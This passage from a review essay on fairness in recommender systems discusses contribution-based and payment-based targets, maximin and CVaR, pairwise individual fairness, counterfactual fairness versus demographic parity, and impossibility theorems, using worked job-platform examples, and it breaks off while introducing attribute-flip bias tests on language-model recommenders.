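This model is highly idealized. Its users are identical, so in equilibrium they all contribute the same amount and no accuracy gap appears. It also divides a total amount of accuracy among users, although good recommendations for one user normally don't make another's worse. The proposed recommender only encourages the right order of groups and does not divide accuracy proportionally. Higher total accuracy also need not make users better off. With ten users, $A(C) = C^{0.1}$ and $\phi(c) = c^2/2$, proportional division raises total accuracy by 27% but lowers each user's net benefit by 31%. This happens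 because users competing for shares give up more data than the improvement is worth to them.

The experiments offer little support so far. In a test on a million MovieLens ratings with one standard neural recommender, the method raised the correlation between contribution and accuracy from 0.26 to 0.34 and left NDCG@10 unchanged at 0.39. The correlation varied by about 0.09 between runs, so the rise may be due to chance.

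The main objection to rewarding contribution is that people often contribute little for reasons they cannot control. Zhang and colleagues accept that users may be inactive because they are new, have limited access or want privacy, and add that service should never fall below a reasonable minimum quality. But they do not say what that minimum should be, and the training objective does not enforce it. A minimum also only partly answers the objection, because someone with poor internet access could still get worse service than others without having done anything to deserve it.

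Li and colleagues take the opposite view of active users, treating them as an advantaged group whose lead in accuracy the system should reduce. Their model served the most active grocery shoppers much better than the rest, which they considered unfair, though a supporter of contribution-based fairness could call it a deserved reward. Which view is right depends on why some people are more active, so more data on accuracy would not settle the question. On a shopping site, one likely reason is that they have more money.

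Rewarding contribution can also produce an accuracy gap between men and women. Suppose a system has an NDCG of 0.40 for high contributors and 0.30 for low contributors, and 60% of men but only 30% of women are high contributors. The average NDCG is then 0.36 for men and 0.33 for women, even though men and women at the same contribution level get equally accurate recommendations.

### Choosing a target other than equality

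Payment is a simpler reason for better service than contribution. Deldjoo, Anelli and colleagues (2019), in *Recommender Systems Fairness Evaluation via Generalized Cross Entropy*, argue that a system should distribute benefits by "merits and needs", and give the example of a site that serves paying subscribers better than free users. Their measure lets the operator choose the fair distribution. With the setting they use, it amounts to

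$$\text{Unfairness} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_g \frac{p_g^2}{q_g} - 1\right)$$

where $p_g$ is group $g$'s share of the total accuracy and $q_g$ is the share it ought to have. In their example, free users get three relevant recommendations between them and paying users get seven. Unfairness is 0.08 if the target is an equal split, but only 0.0025 if paying users are due two thirds.

The formula does not show an operator which target is right, and it ignores how good the recommendations are. Deldjoo and colleagues tested seven recommenders on Amazon data with a target that gave the most active quarter of users 70% of the benefit. The recommender that scored as fairest picked products at random. All of its few hits went to very active users, for whom its NDCG@10 was 0.0005, compared with 0.0036 for a method based on similar items.

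### Priority to the worst-off

Another view is that fairness depends on how well a system serves the people it serves worst, not on how far behind others they are. It draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls thought they would choose two principles. The first guarantees equal basic rights and liberties. The second includes the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they make the worst-off position as good as it can be. The corresponding decision rule, maximin, is to pick the option whose worst outcome is best.

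Suppose a job platform can choose between three recommenders, and half its users are women:

| Recommender | NDCG for men | NDCG for women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Equal accuracy favours A, and maximizing the average favours C. Maximin favours B, because women get better recommendations from it than from either of the others. A supporter of maximin would ask why women should put up with worse recommendations just so that men have them too. (This is the levelling-down objection to equality.)

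Researchers have applied maximin to both individuals and groups. Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, study a platform that must also give every item a fair chance, so some users have to get less than their best match. They divide the expected value of each user's recommendation by the value of that user's best item, and aim to maximize the lowest ratio. Without the division, one user who liked nothing in the catalogue could determine the minimum whatever the system recommended. They apply maximin to individuals because platforms often don't know which groups their users belong to.

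The lowest individual value is sensitive to outliers, as Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026) note in *Equity by Design*. They instead use conditional value at risk (CVaR), which focuses on the groups that lose most. Let $L_g$ be group $g$'s loss, the average fraction by which its members' lists fall short of the best lists possible for them. With $G$ groups, the system minimises

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{\tau \ge 0}\left[\tau + \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\max(L_g - \tau,\ 0)\right]$$

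Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst-off share $1-\alpha$ of the groups. If four groups have losses of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, CVaR is 0.25 at $\alpha = 0$, which counts all four, 0.4 at $\alpha = 0.5$, which counts the worst two, and 0.5 at $\alpha = 0.75$, which counts only the worst. An operator can therefore use $\alpha$ to choose a point between minimizing the average loss and minimizing the loss of the worst-off group (maximin). In some of their tests, Seputis and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.95, which counts only the worst-off 5% of groups. With 18 groups or fewer, that is less than one group, so the result is the same as maximin.

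In experiments that grouped users mainly by favourite genre or product category, disadvantaged groups got 20% to 40% less relevance than advantaged ones when the system maximized either the average or the lowest individual value. Using conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead narrowed these differences with little loss to anyone else.

Neither method addresses gaps in how accurately the model predicts different groups' tastes, because both treat its predictions as correct. If the platform had no duty to spread exposure among items, it could give each user the items with the highest predicted scores. Both measures would then be perfect, even if the predictions for women were very inaccurate. Greenwood and colleagues prove that treating predictions as correct can, in the worst case, give a user whose tastes the platform doesn't know the items that people like least overall, even though the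 algorithm is designed to protect the worst-off user. In their prototype for recommending research papers, users with little data did get poor recommendations, but giving items fair exposure did not make this worse on average.

An operator could apply maximin to measured accuracy instead, but the minimum is often zero. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) tested four language models as job recommenders, with and without users' personal details in the prompt. They divided users into 36 groups by degree, experience and field of study. In all eight tests, the average NDCG in the worst-off quarter of groups was zero, so this version of maximin could not distinguish between the systems. The median group had only seven users.

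The philosophical objection to maximin is that it ignores everyone except the worst-off. Suppose one recommender has an NDCG of 0.60 for 99% of users and 0.30 for the rest, while another has 0.31 for everyone. Maximin requires choosing the second. The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality*, argued that the principle leads to absurd decisions, and that people who did not know their own place in society would maximize expected utility. If NDCG measured utility, they would choose the first recommender and C in the table. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, Rawls later said that the maximin rule alone cannot justify the difference principle. He was also writing about the basic institutions of a society, where a bad outcome can ruin a life. Such caution is harder to defend for film recommendations.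 CVaR with a moderate $\alpha$ avoids the most extreme results because it prioritizes the worst-off groups without ignoring all the others.

### Treating similar users alike

Under individual fairness, two users are entitled to equally accurate recommendations only if they are alike. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, point out that some users have short histories or very specific tastes, for which the catalogue has few relevant items. They think comparing these users with people who watch only popular films is a mistake.

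Earlier measures of individual fairness looked either at differences in accuracy between users, however unlike they were, or at whether similar users got similar items, whether or not they wanted them. Rampisela and colleagues combine the two in Pairwise User unFairness (PUF). For $m$ users, with $S(u)$ the accuracy of user $u$'s list and a similarity between 0 and 1 for each pair,

$$\text{PUF} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{u<u'} \text{sim}(u,u')\,\big|S(u)-S(u')\big|$$

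In a simplified example, Ann and Bob have almost the same history, with a similarity of 0.9, and so do Cat and Dan. Every other pair has a similarity of 0.1.

| | Ann | Bob | Cat | Dan | Gap between women and men | PUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.133 |
| System 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.027 |

Both systems have an average accuracy of 0.4 for women and for men, and the same spread of accuracy across users. But System 1 is three times as accurate for Ann as for Bob, although they have almost the same history. PUF is five times as high for System 1 as for the other system because it gives the most weight to differences in accuracy between similar users.

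Group averages can conceal large differences between individuals. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela and colleagues measured inequality in NDCG with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same score and approaches 1 when one person has everything. For one language model recommending films, the index was 0.13 between 12 groups defined by gender, age and employment, but 0.71 between individuals. Much of this difference arises because about 62% of users got no relevant film. Even if all the other users had the same score, the index between individuals would be about 0.62. Some of the users who got no relevant film may have been unlucky, and averaging over a group removes much of the effect of luck.

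Rampisela and colleagues tested PUF on four datasets with seven recommenders. In one test, they started with only relevant items in every user's list, then replaced them with irrelevant ones for 10% of users at a time. Inequality should be greatest when half the users have good lists, and PUF rose and fell accordingly. The Gini index kept rising as the recommendations got worse. However, PUF can also be low because a system serves everyone badly. On one of the film datasets, the recommender with the lowest PUF was also the least accurate.

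A deeper problem is deciding which users are similar. Rampisela and colleagues acknowledge that there is no single correct answer, and compare users' interaction histories. If a job platform has hidden engineering jobs from women, a woman and a man with the same interests will have different histories, so PUF will give little weight to the difference in how well the platform serves them. PUF also largely ignores gaps between active and inactive users. One of their similarity measures, the Jaccard index, divides the number of items that two users share by the number that either has chosen. If one user has 5 items and another has 200, the index cannot exceed 0.025, even if all 5 are among the 200. Using PUF therefore partly assumes that less active users have no claim to equal service.

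### Starting from the harm

Ekstrand and Pera (2022), in *Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys*, doubt that any one measure or method suits every case. They regard an accuracy gap as a symptom of the actual problem, which is that the system gives some users poor recommendations. The remedy should depend on the cause. If a music service works badly for listeners in one region because it has poor information about their songs, the service should improve that information. Training a model to minimise the gap might instead make recommendations worse for everyone else, which makes users compete for good recommendations that they could all have.

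The harm may also have little to do with accuracy. A blind user needs a site that works with a screen reader, and a child may need books at the right reading level or a different interface. For example, one design team let children hold up a toy truck to get recommendations for programmes about trucks. Ekstrand and Pera consider removing gender from user embeddings appropriate if the harm is stereotyping, but they do not recommend one technique for every complaint. They still want companies to compare accuracy between groups, because a gap can be a sign that something is wrong.

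This approach makes it harder to hold a company to account. An outsider can check whether a gap exceeds a fixed limit more easily than whether the company has diagnosed the problem correctly or chosen a suitable remedy. A company could also keep looking for causes indefinitely while the affected users still get poor recommendations.

Interviews suggest that people who build recommenders adapt their measures to each system, though often because they have no better option. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews from 2022 with 11 technical staff at seven technology companies, each with over a billion customers a year. The staff usually began with measures from earlier projects, which one of them called "intuition-based", and then looked for unexpected results. They typically created more than five new measures per project. Some had no time to read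 the research, and others found its measures hard to adapt. About half had trouble reusing even their own company's measures because the documentation was poor.

The eleven volunteers whom Yan and colleagues interviewed all spent 10% or less of their time on fairness. Two said that they had thousands of user groups to consider, so equal accuracy for every group looks unrealistic. Fairness specialists usually joined only after a system had launched. The staff found the legal department's instructions much clearer than guidance on fairness. One said that they would normally remove a feature if the fairness team objected to it, but would need a broader discussion about anything that took a lot of work. If this is typical, companies may be slow to act on the kind of diagnosis that Ekstrand and Pera recommend. However, eleven volunteers cannot represent the whole industry, and Yan and colleagues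 did not interview the fairness teams.

*RecSys Fairness Metrics* (2022) found that practitioners had too little guidance on choosing between the dozens of published measures, and used interviews to start developing a framework for that choice. Researchers in such studies mostly ask a company's staff, not its users, what is fair. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes a study in which researchers interviewed 23 employees of Kiva, a micro-lending platform, about how to weigh the interests of lenders and borrowers, but did not involve either group directly.

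## Whether group differences in taste should count

If men and women wanted the same things in the same proportions, a perfect recommender would satisfy both equal accuracy and demographic parity. When their tastes differ, it can satisfy only equal accuracy. Someone then has to decide whether a recommender should reflect the difference or correct for it.

### One job advertisement per person

Suppose a platform shows each user one advertisement, for either an engineering job or a nursing job. Of 100 men, 80 want engineering and 20 want nursing. Of 100 women, 40 want engineering and 60 want nursing. A perfect recommender shows everyone the job they want. Its hit rate, the share of users who see the job they want, is 100% for both groups, so there is no accuracy gap. But 80% of men and 40% of women see the engineering job, which violates demographic parity.

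To satisfy parity, the platform must show engineering to the same share $q$ of each group. It loses least accuracy by giving priority to people who want engineering. For any $q$ from 0.4 to 0.8, the hit rates are then

$$\text{men: } q + 0.2 \qquad \text{women: } 0.4 + (1-q) = 1.4 - q$$

When $q$ is in this range, every man who sees engineering wants it, and the 20% of men who want nursing see nursing. Every woman who wants engineering sees it, and every woman who sees nursing wants it. The average of the two hit rates is 80% for any $q$ in this range and lower outside it. Parity therefore lowers average accuracy by at least 20 points, and $q$ determines how the loss is split between men and women.

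| Share of each group shown engineering | Hit rate, men | Hit rate, women |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 60% |

Only $q = 0.6$ closes the accuracy gap, but it leaves both groups worse off than perfect lists would. A platform has little reason to choose it if one group is larger. If 80% of users are men, $q = 0.8$ gives the highest average accuracy under parity. Men then lose no accuracy and women bear the entire loss, even if the platform adopted parity for women's benefit.

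The equality at $q = 0.6$ is also superficial, because the errors cancel out in the overall hit rate. Of the people who want engineering, 75% of the men and 100% of the women see it. Of those who want nursing, 100% of the men and 67% of the women see it. Parity by item category addresses this problem.

Another advantage of perfect lists is that nobody would want to swap advertisements with anyone else. At $q = 0.6$, 20 men and 20 women would want to. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019) argues that requiring similar outcomes for similarly qualified people can leave the people the rule protects with outcomes they like less. It proposes allowing departures from such a rule when they follow people's preferences. On that view, the women who see nursing advertisements have no complaint as long as nursing is what they want.

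### What the same person would have wanted

The perfect lists may still fail a causal criterion, depending on where the difference in taste comes from. Suppose a background variable $U$, spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups, represents everything other than gender that affects which job a person wants. A man wants engineering if his $U$ is below 0.8, and a woman if hers is below 0.4, so 80% of men and 40% of women want engineering, as above.

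A woman with $U = 0.5$ wants nursing. By the three-step calculation described earlier, she would have wanted engineering if she had been a man. The perfect recommender shows her nursing but would have shown her engineering in that case, so it is not counterfactually fair to her or to anyone else with $U$ between 0.4 and 0.8.

To be counterfactually fair, the platform must choose the advertisement using only $U$. Because $U$ has the same distribution among men and women, any such rule also satisfies demographic parity. For example, the platform could show engineering to everyone with $U$ below 0.6, which gives both groups the 80% hit rate in the table.

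The perfect recommender still passes an attribute-flip test, because the test changes a woman's gender only after her tastes have formed. Counterfactual fairness instead compares her recommendations with those she would have received had she been a man all along.

It is hard to settle which of these changes matters. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) discusses a Black defendant, Bob, whom a court is assessing for his risk of reoffending. To imagine Bob as White, one could suppose that his parents were White, or that his grandparents were White too. One must also decide whether he would have grown up in the same neighbourhood. According to the paper, research has no established answers to such questions.

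### Two worldviews

Equality of opportunity rests on the assumption that "what you see is what you get", and demographic parity on the assumption that "we're all equal". *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) introduced both assumptions and defines them using three spaces. The construct space contains the qualities a decision should depend on, such as an applicant's determination. The observed space contains measurements of those qualities, such as a questionnaire score. The decision space contains the outcomes.

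"What you see is what you get" means that the distance between any two people is nearly the same in the observed space as in the construct space. "We're all equal" means that the groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space. Friedler and colleagues prove that when the second assumption holds, a method that gives every group nearly the same outcomes does not discriminate. If the groups really differ, the same method discriminates against the group that is better at the task.

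Nobody can observe the construct space directly. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) points out that one therefore has to make an assumption about it before calling a prediction discriminatory.

In the job example, the records are accurate, and more women than men want nursing. A supporter of perfect lists would take people's present wants as the construct, so the "what you see is what you get" assumption holds. A supporter of parity could take $U$ as the construct, in which case the groups are equal. Both would accept the same data and causal model but disagree about what the platform should show.

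Friedler and colleagues also allow "we're all equal" to mean that the groups differ but a decision-maker should treat them as if they did not. The mathematics is the same with either meaning. The second meaning makes sense if the difference results from something people could not control, such as the quality of their local school. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) traces many disputes about fairness measures to the same question of whether group differences come from personal choices or structural bias.

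### Circumstance and effort

The economist John Roemer tries to define which differences people should be held responsible for by distinguishing circumstances, such as family background, from effort, a label for everything that can justify an unequal outcome. Friedler and colleagues connect this distinction to timing. Roemer suggests that people's worldviews differ because they disagree about when in a person's life society should equalize opportunities, and when the person's own choices should begin to count.

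*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) applies several theories of equal opportunity to algorithms. A libertarian theory would let a company use any data it lawfully holds, including gender. Formal equality of opportunity rules out using gender directly but accepts indirect effects, so a recommender that ignores gender and follows each user's history satisfies it. Substantive equality of opportunity also requires fair access to the qualifications people compete with.

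Two substantive theories differ in how they compare effort. The Rawlsian version requires people who make the same effort to have the same prospects, whatever their circumstances. Let $F(\cdot \mid c, e)$ be the distribution of benefits among people with circumstances $c$ and effort $e$. Then for all circumstances $c$ and $c'$ and every level of effort,

$$F(\cdot \mid c, e) = F(\cdot \mid c', e)$$

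The luck egalitarian version, which follows Roemer, accounts for the effect circumstances may have on effort by replacing $e$ with $\pi$, a person's effort rank among people in the same circumstances. In an example from Heidari and colleagues, Alice and Bob have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. The Rawlsian version gives Alice the same job prospects as Bob, while the luck egalitarian version gives her the same prospects as Ben, because she and Ben are each the more educated person of their gender.

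In the job example, $U$ is this kind of rank. If a woman and a man both have $U = 0.3$, the share of women more attracted to engineering than she is equals the share of men more attracted to it than he is. Whether the perfect recommender gives them equal opportunity depends on who is compared with whom and what counts as a benefit.

| People compared | Benefit is seeing the engineering job | Benefit is seeing the job one wants |
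|---|---|---|
| Men and women who want the same job | Equal | Equal |
| Men and women with the same $U$ | Unequal | Equal |

Only one of the four combinations counts against perfect lists, the one in which a person's taste is a circumstance and the engineering job is a benefit even to someone who does not want it. An unwanted job could plausibly be a benefit if engineering pays much better. It is much less plausible that an unwanted film is a benefit, which is a good reason to let differences in taste count for entertainment but be cautious about jobs.

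Heidari and colleagues use the same theories to identify the moral assumptions behind existing criteria. For each criterion, they ask what people are due based on their effort and what they actually receive.

| Criterion | What a person is due | What a person receives |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same as everyone else | The prediction |
| Equalized odds | Their true label | The prediction |
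| Equal accuracy | The same as everyone else | The squared error |
| Predictive value parity | The prediction | Their true label |

The first three are Rawlsian. Equalized odds assumes that people with the same label are equally responsible for it, which is doubtful when past injustice helped produce the label. Equal accuracy treats harmful and helpful errors alike. Heidari and colleagues consider this a fundamental problem, because it counts overpaying an employee the same as underpaying one. The objection is weaker for recommendations, where an error usually means the user misses something they want.

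Predictive value parity requires a given prediction to be correct equally often in each group. Heidari and colleagues classify it as luck egalitarian, but it fits that category only loosely. They treat everyone with a positive prediction as having the same rank. If 80% of men and 40% of women receive a positive prediction, that prediction covers a much wider range of ranks among men than among women.

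Roemer leaves it to society to decide what counts as effort. Taste is a difficult case, because people do not usually choose their tastes or work for them. But treating all tastes as circumstance would leave a recommender with almost no basis for its recommendations.

### Tastes formed under unequal conditions

Philosophers call a preference adaptive if a person formed it by adjusting to limited options. If some women prefer nursing because engineering never seemed open to them, recommending nursing to them still counts as a success under accuracy measures.

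However, a platform that knows some preferences are adaptive still does not know what to show instead. In the example, 40 of the 60 women who want nursing would have wanted engineering if they had been men, while the other 20 would have wanted nursing anyway. The platform cannot use their yes-or-no preferences to distinguish the two groups. Men's tastes may be adaptive too, since boys may learn that nursing is not for them. By the same model, 40 of the 80 men who want engineering would have wanted nursing if they had been women. The platform also cannot determine from the model whether 40%, 60% or 80% of people would want engineering in a world without such expectations.

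A preference can also be a person's own wherever it came from. A woman who has thought it over and wants to be a nurse could reasonably resent a platform that hides nursing jobs from her on the assumption that her upbringing misled her.

One way to respect both points is to find out which preferences people endorse. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that clicks and viewing time are poor evidence of second-order desires, meaning desires about what to desire. It draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who held that learning what people prefer requires introspection and discussion as well as observing their choices. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) proposes that recommenders learn how users would like their preferences to develop. The proposal still allows recommenders to change preferences, because users often consent to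 the change.

A platform could then show nursing jobs to a woman content with her preference for them, and include some engineering jobs for a woman who would like to broaden hers. This would be better than guessing from gender. But second-order desires can be adaptive too, since someone may have learned not to wish she wanted engineering jobs.

### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

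In the job example, every rule based on $U$ alone satisfies demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the connection between counterfactual fairness and demographic parity is general and runs in both directions. If they are right, platforms could skip the difficult causal modelling and match the groups' outcomes instead.

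One argument is that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. Background variables are independent of gender, and changing gender does not change a counterfactually fair prediction, so the predictions must have the same distribution in both groups.

For the other direction, they start with any predictor that satisfies parity and treat its output as an estimate of a person's background variable. Parity makes this output independent of gender, as a background variable should be. They then define a new predictor that returns only this estimate, so changing gender while holding the estimate fixed leaves the prediction unchanged.

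In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), one of the researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, replies that this last argument confuses a number computed from data with a cause in the world. If a woman had been a man, her history might have been different, and so might the number computed from it. Holding the number fixed assumes what the proof is meant to show.

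For instance, suppose the platform in the job example knows each user's gender and which job they want, but not their $U$. It can satisfy demographic parity at $q = 0.6$ by showing engineering to all the women who want it, a random three quarters of the men who want it, and a random third of the women who want nursing. A man who wants nursing never sees engineering. As a woman he would still have wanted nursing, because his $U$ is above 0.8, but he would have had a one-in-three chance of seeing engineering. The platform is therefore not counterfactually fair, even though it satisfies demographic parity.

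With so little information, a platform can be counterfactually fair only by showing engineering to everyone with the same probability, regardless of what they want. The average hit rate is then at most 60%, compared with 80% under parity and 100% for perfect lists.

Silva gives a more general counterexample with normally distributed scores. Standardising the scores within each group, by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, makes the two distributions identical. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the scores people would have as men and as women. If someone's standardised score is $z$, their standardised score as a member of the other group would have mean $\rho z$ and variance $1 - \rho^2$. With $\rho = 0.5$, a man two standard deviations above the men's average would, as a woman, have been on average one standard deviation above the women's. The standardised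 score is counterfactually fair only if $\rho = 1$, and $\rho$ cannot be estimated from data because nobody has a score as both a man and a woman.

Rosenblatt and Witter concede that parity need not produce counterfactual fairness once the causal model is fixed. Their theorem lets the analyst choose the model after seeing the predictor. That makes the theorem nearly useless for an audit, because the causes of people's tastes do not depend on which model would make a platform look fair.

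Their first argument is sounder, and Silva accepts it for the simplest causal graphs. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies parity in the Berkeley admissions example if gender shares no hidden causes with the other variables. An auditor who makes that assumption can use a failure of parity as evidence against counterfactual fairness. But Berkeley would fail the parity test even if every department had treated men and women alike. Silva points out that path-specific criteria, under which Berkeley's admissions could still count as fair, have no simple connection to parity.

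Counterfactual fairness does not guarantee demographic parity when gender is correlated with something it does not cause. If women on a platform happen to be younger than men, a system that uses only age can be counterfactually fair and still show women fewer engineering jobs. Kusner and colleagues note that parity can also fail when a system has to estimate the background variables, though they prove that it follows when gender and the other data determine these variables exactly.

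In the job example, the average $U$ is 0.2 for women who want engineering, 0.4 for men who want engineering, 0.7 for women who want nursing and 0.9 for men who want nursing. Suppose a platform uses these averages as its estimates and shows engineering to everyone whose estimate is below 0.5. It reproduces the perfect lists and violates both criteria, even though it tried to base its decisions on $U$.

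Counterfactual fairness also restricts who benefits within each group more than demographic parity does. Under demographic parity, a university could admit only the women who had faced the fewest barriers, as *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) shows that, under one set of causal assumptions, counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity among people with the same value of a background variable $U$. On the job platform, men and women would need the same chance of seeing engineering jobs at each value of $U$, not just on average.

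### When the data misrepresent the groups

Anthis and Veitch show that counterfactual fairness can be equivalent to different group criteria, depending on why gender and the recorded outcome are correlated. The job-platform examples in the table illustrate their three cases.

| Source of the correlation | Example | Equivalent criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Gender affects the record but not the true outcome | The platform hid engineering jobs from women, so equal interest led to unequal clicks | Demographic parity |
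| Gender and the outcome affect who is in the data | Women who want engineering tend to use a different site | Equalized odds |
| Gender and other features affect who is in the data | People join depending on their gender and past work, which shapes what they want | Calibration |

Calibration here means that a given prediction is equally likely to be correct for either group. Anthis and Veitch tested the results by adding each kind of bias to American income data. In each case, their counterfactually fair predictor came within half a percentage point of satisfying the matching criterion and missed the other two by 8 to 82 points.

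The experiment also suggests that fairness can appear to reduce accuracy because the records are biased. The counterfactually fair predictor was less accurate than an ordinary one on the biased data, where gender affected the record (77.0% against 82.8%), but more accurate on data without the bias (82.0% against 80.3%).

These equivalences assume that gender does not affect the true outcome and that causal effects do not cancel out exactly. They therefore cover cases where the data show a difference in taste that is exaggerated or not real. In the job example, gender does affect what people want, so the theorem does not apply. A causal graph can show that a difference in taste is real and where it comes from, but whether a recommender should act on it is a moral question.

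### How far the impossibility theorems apply

Some criteria conflict even if everyone agrees about the data. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider systems that estimate the probability that a person has some property, such as an interest in a product. They ask for three things:

- calibration within groups: of the men with a score of 0.7, 70% have the property, and likewise for women and for every other score;
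- balance for the positive class: people who have the property get the same average score in both groups;
- balance for the negative class: so do people who lack it.

They prove that all three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate, the share of people with the property. A short calculation shows why. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, $x$ the average score of people with the property and $y$ the average score of people without it. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate:

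$$p = p\,x + (1-p)\,y \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\,(1-x) = (1-p)\,y$$

Balance requires $x$ and $y$ to be the same for both groups. If $p$ differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, which is perfect prediction.

In the job example, suppose the platform does not know which job each user wants but has a clue that is right 75% of the time for both men and women. If the clue points to engineering, there is a 92% chance that a man wants engineering but only a 67% chance that a woman does, because a smaller share of women want it. With calibrated scores, men who want engineering get an average score of 0.84, and women who want it get 0.55. An auction that relied on these scores would favour men even among people who want the same job.

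The platform could follow the clue for everyone, or it could also use gender to make its best guess. For men, that guess is engineering, whatever the clue.

| | Follow the clue | Use the clue and gender |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, men | 75% | 80% |
| Hit rate, women | 75% | 75% |
| Men who want engineering and see it | 75% | 100% |
| Women who want engineering and see it | 75% | 75% |
| Men who want nursing and see it | 75% | 0% |

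Using gender makes recommendations more accurate for men than for women because more men share the same preference, even though the clue is equally reliable for both groups. Using only the clue closes this gap by lowering men's overall accuracy, without improving women's. It does help the men who want nursing, who would otherwise never see it recommended, so it is not pure levelling down.

Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that when base rates differ, no score can satisfy both demographic parity and calibration. A score can satisfy both parity and equalized odds only if it carries no information about the outcome.

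Alexandra Chouldechova proved a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes it as a conflict between equal predictive values and equal error rates when base rates differ. For a group with base rate $p$, the false positive rate (FPR) depends on precision and recall:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot\text{recall}$$

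If precision and recall are equal across groups but $p$ is not, the false positive rates must differ unless precision is perfect.

These theorems concern one yes-or-no question about each person, so they apply directly to each item a recommender might show, but not in the same way to the accuracy of a whole list. On the job platform, following the clue gives men and women the same overall accuracy despite their different tastes. Everyone wants one job and sees one job, so precision and recall both equal the hit rate and cannot conflict.

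When users have different numbers of relevant items, the conflict can be worse for lists than for classifiers. A classifier can have equal precision and equal recall across groups if the groups' false positive rates are allowed to differ, but a recommender with lists of fixed length cannot. Perfect prediction does not remove this conflict, although it resolves the one in the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

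Related conflicts occur in other settings. *Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness* (2023) extends the trade-off between calibration and error rates to rankings, but its groups consist of ranked items, not users. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) proves that fairness guarantees based on utility can be incompatible if they normalise utility differently. This can also happen with NDCG, which divides each user's total by the ideal score. Perfect lists of ten for a user with 2 relevant items and a user with 20 both have an NDCG of 1, but their totals before the division are 1.63 and 4.54.

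The conflicts may be small in practice. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports that, on 18 real-world datasets, many models came close to satisfying criteria that are incompatible in theory. Kleinberg and colleagues show that satisfying all three of their conditions nearly exactly requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but a looser tolerance can be met with less equal base rates or less accurate prediction. If 62% of men and 58% of women wanted engineering, the same clue would give the men and women who want it average scores of 0.71 and 0.68, a difference of 3 points instead of 29.

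Heidari and colleagues doubt that satisfying all the criteria at once is usually desirable. Equalized odds assumes that people with the same true label are equally deserving, while predictive value parity assumes this of people with the same prediction. They argue that at most one of these assumptions is morally acceptable in most settings, so a system that violates the other criterion need not be unfair.

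## What changing a user's stated gender or age shows

A large language model can recommend films when given a list of what a user has watched and asked for ten more. Researchers can write "The user is a woman" in one copy of the prompt and "The user is a man" in another, and compare the recommendations. This attribute-flip test is easy to run and requires neither access to the model's parameters nor knowledge of anyone's real gender. It is harder to run on collaborative filtering systems because they usually have no input for gender.

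Changing a user's stated gender or age leaves the interaction history fixed, so this test measures only the direct effect of the stated attribute. On the job platform described earlier, it would detect the 5-point direct effect of being a woman but not the 21 points that come through the interaction history.

A changed list also does not by itself show an accuracy gap. Let $L(h,a)$ be the list for history $h$ and stated gender $a$, which is $w$ or $m$, and let $S_u$ be the accuracy of a list for user $u$, such as its NDCG.

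| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| List change | $1 - \text{similarity of } L(h_u,w) \text{ and } L(h_u,m)$ |
| Accuracy change for one user | $S_u(L(h_u,w)) - S_u(L(h_u,m))$ |
| Accuracy gap | average $S_u(L(h_u,w))$ over women, minus average $S_u(L(h_u,m))$ over men |

Changing a user's stated gender or age can completely change the recommendation list while leaving it just as accurate for that user. If a system ignores stated gender, changing it affects neither the list nor its accuracy, but the system can still predict men's tastes better than women's.

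### The first tests, on ChatGPT

In *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2023) introduced a benchmark called FaiRLLM. They wrote prompts that described the user as a fan of one of 500 singers or 500 film directors and asked for 20 songs or films. They then added one of eight attributes to each prompt, including gender, age, race and religion.

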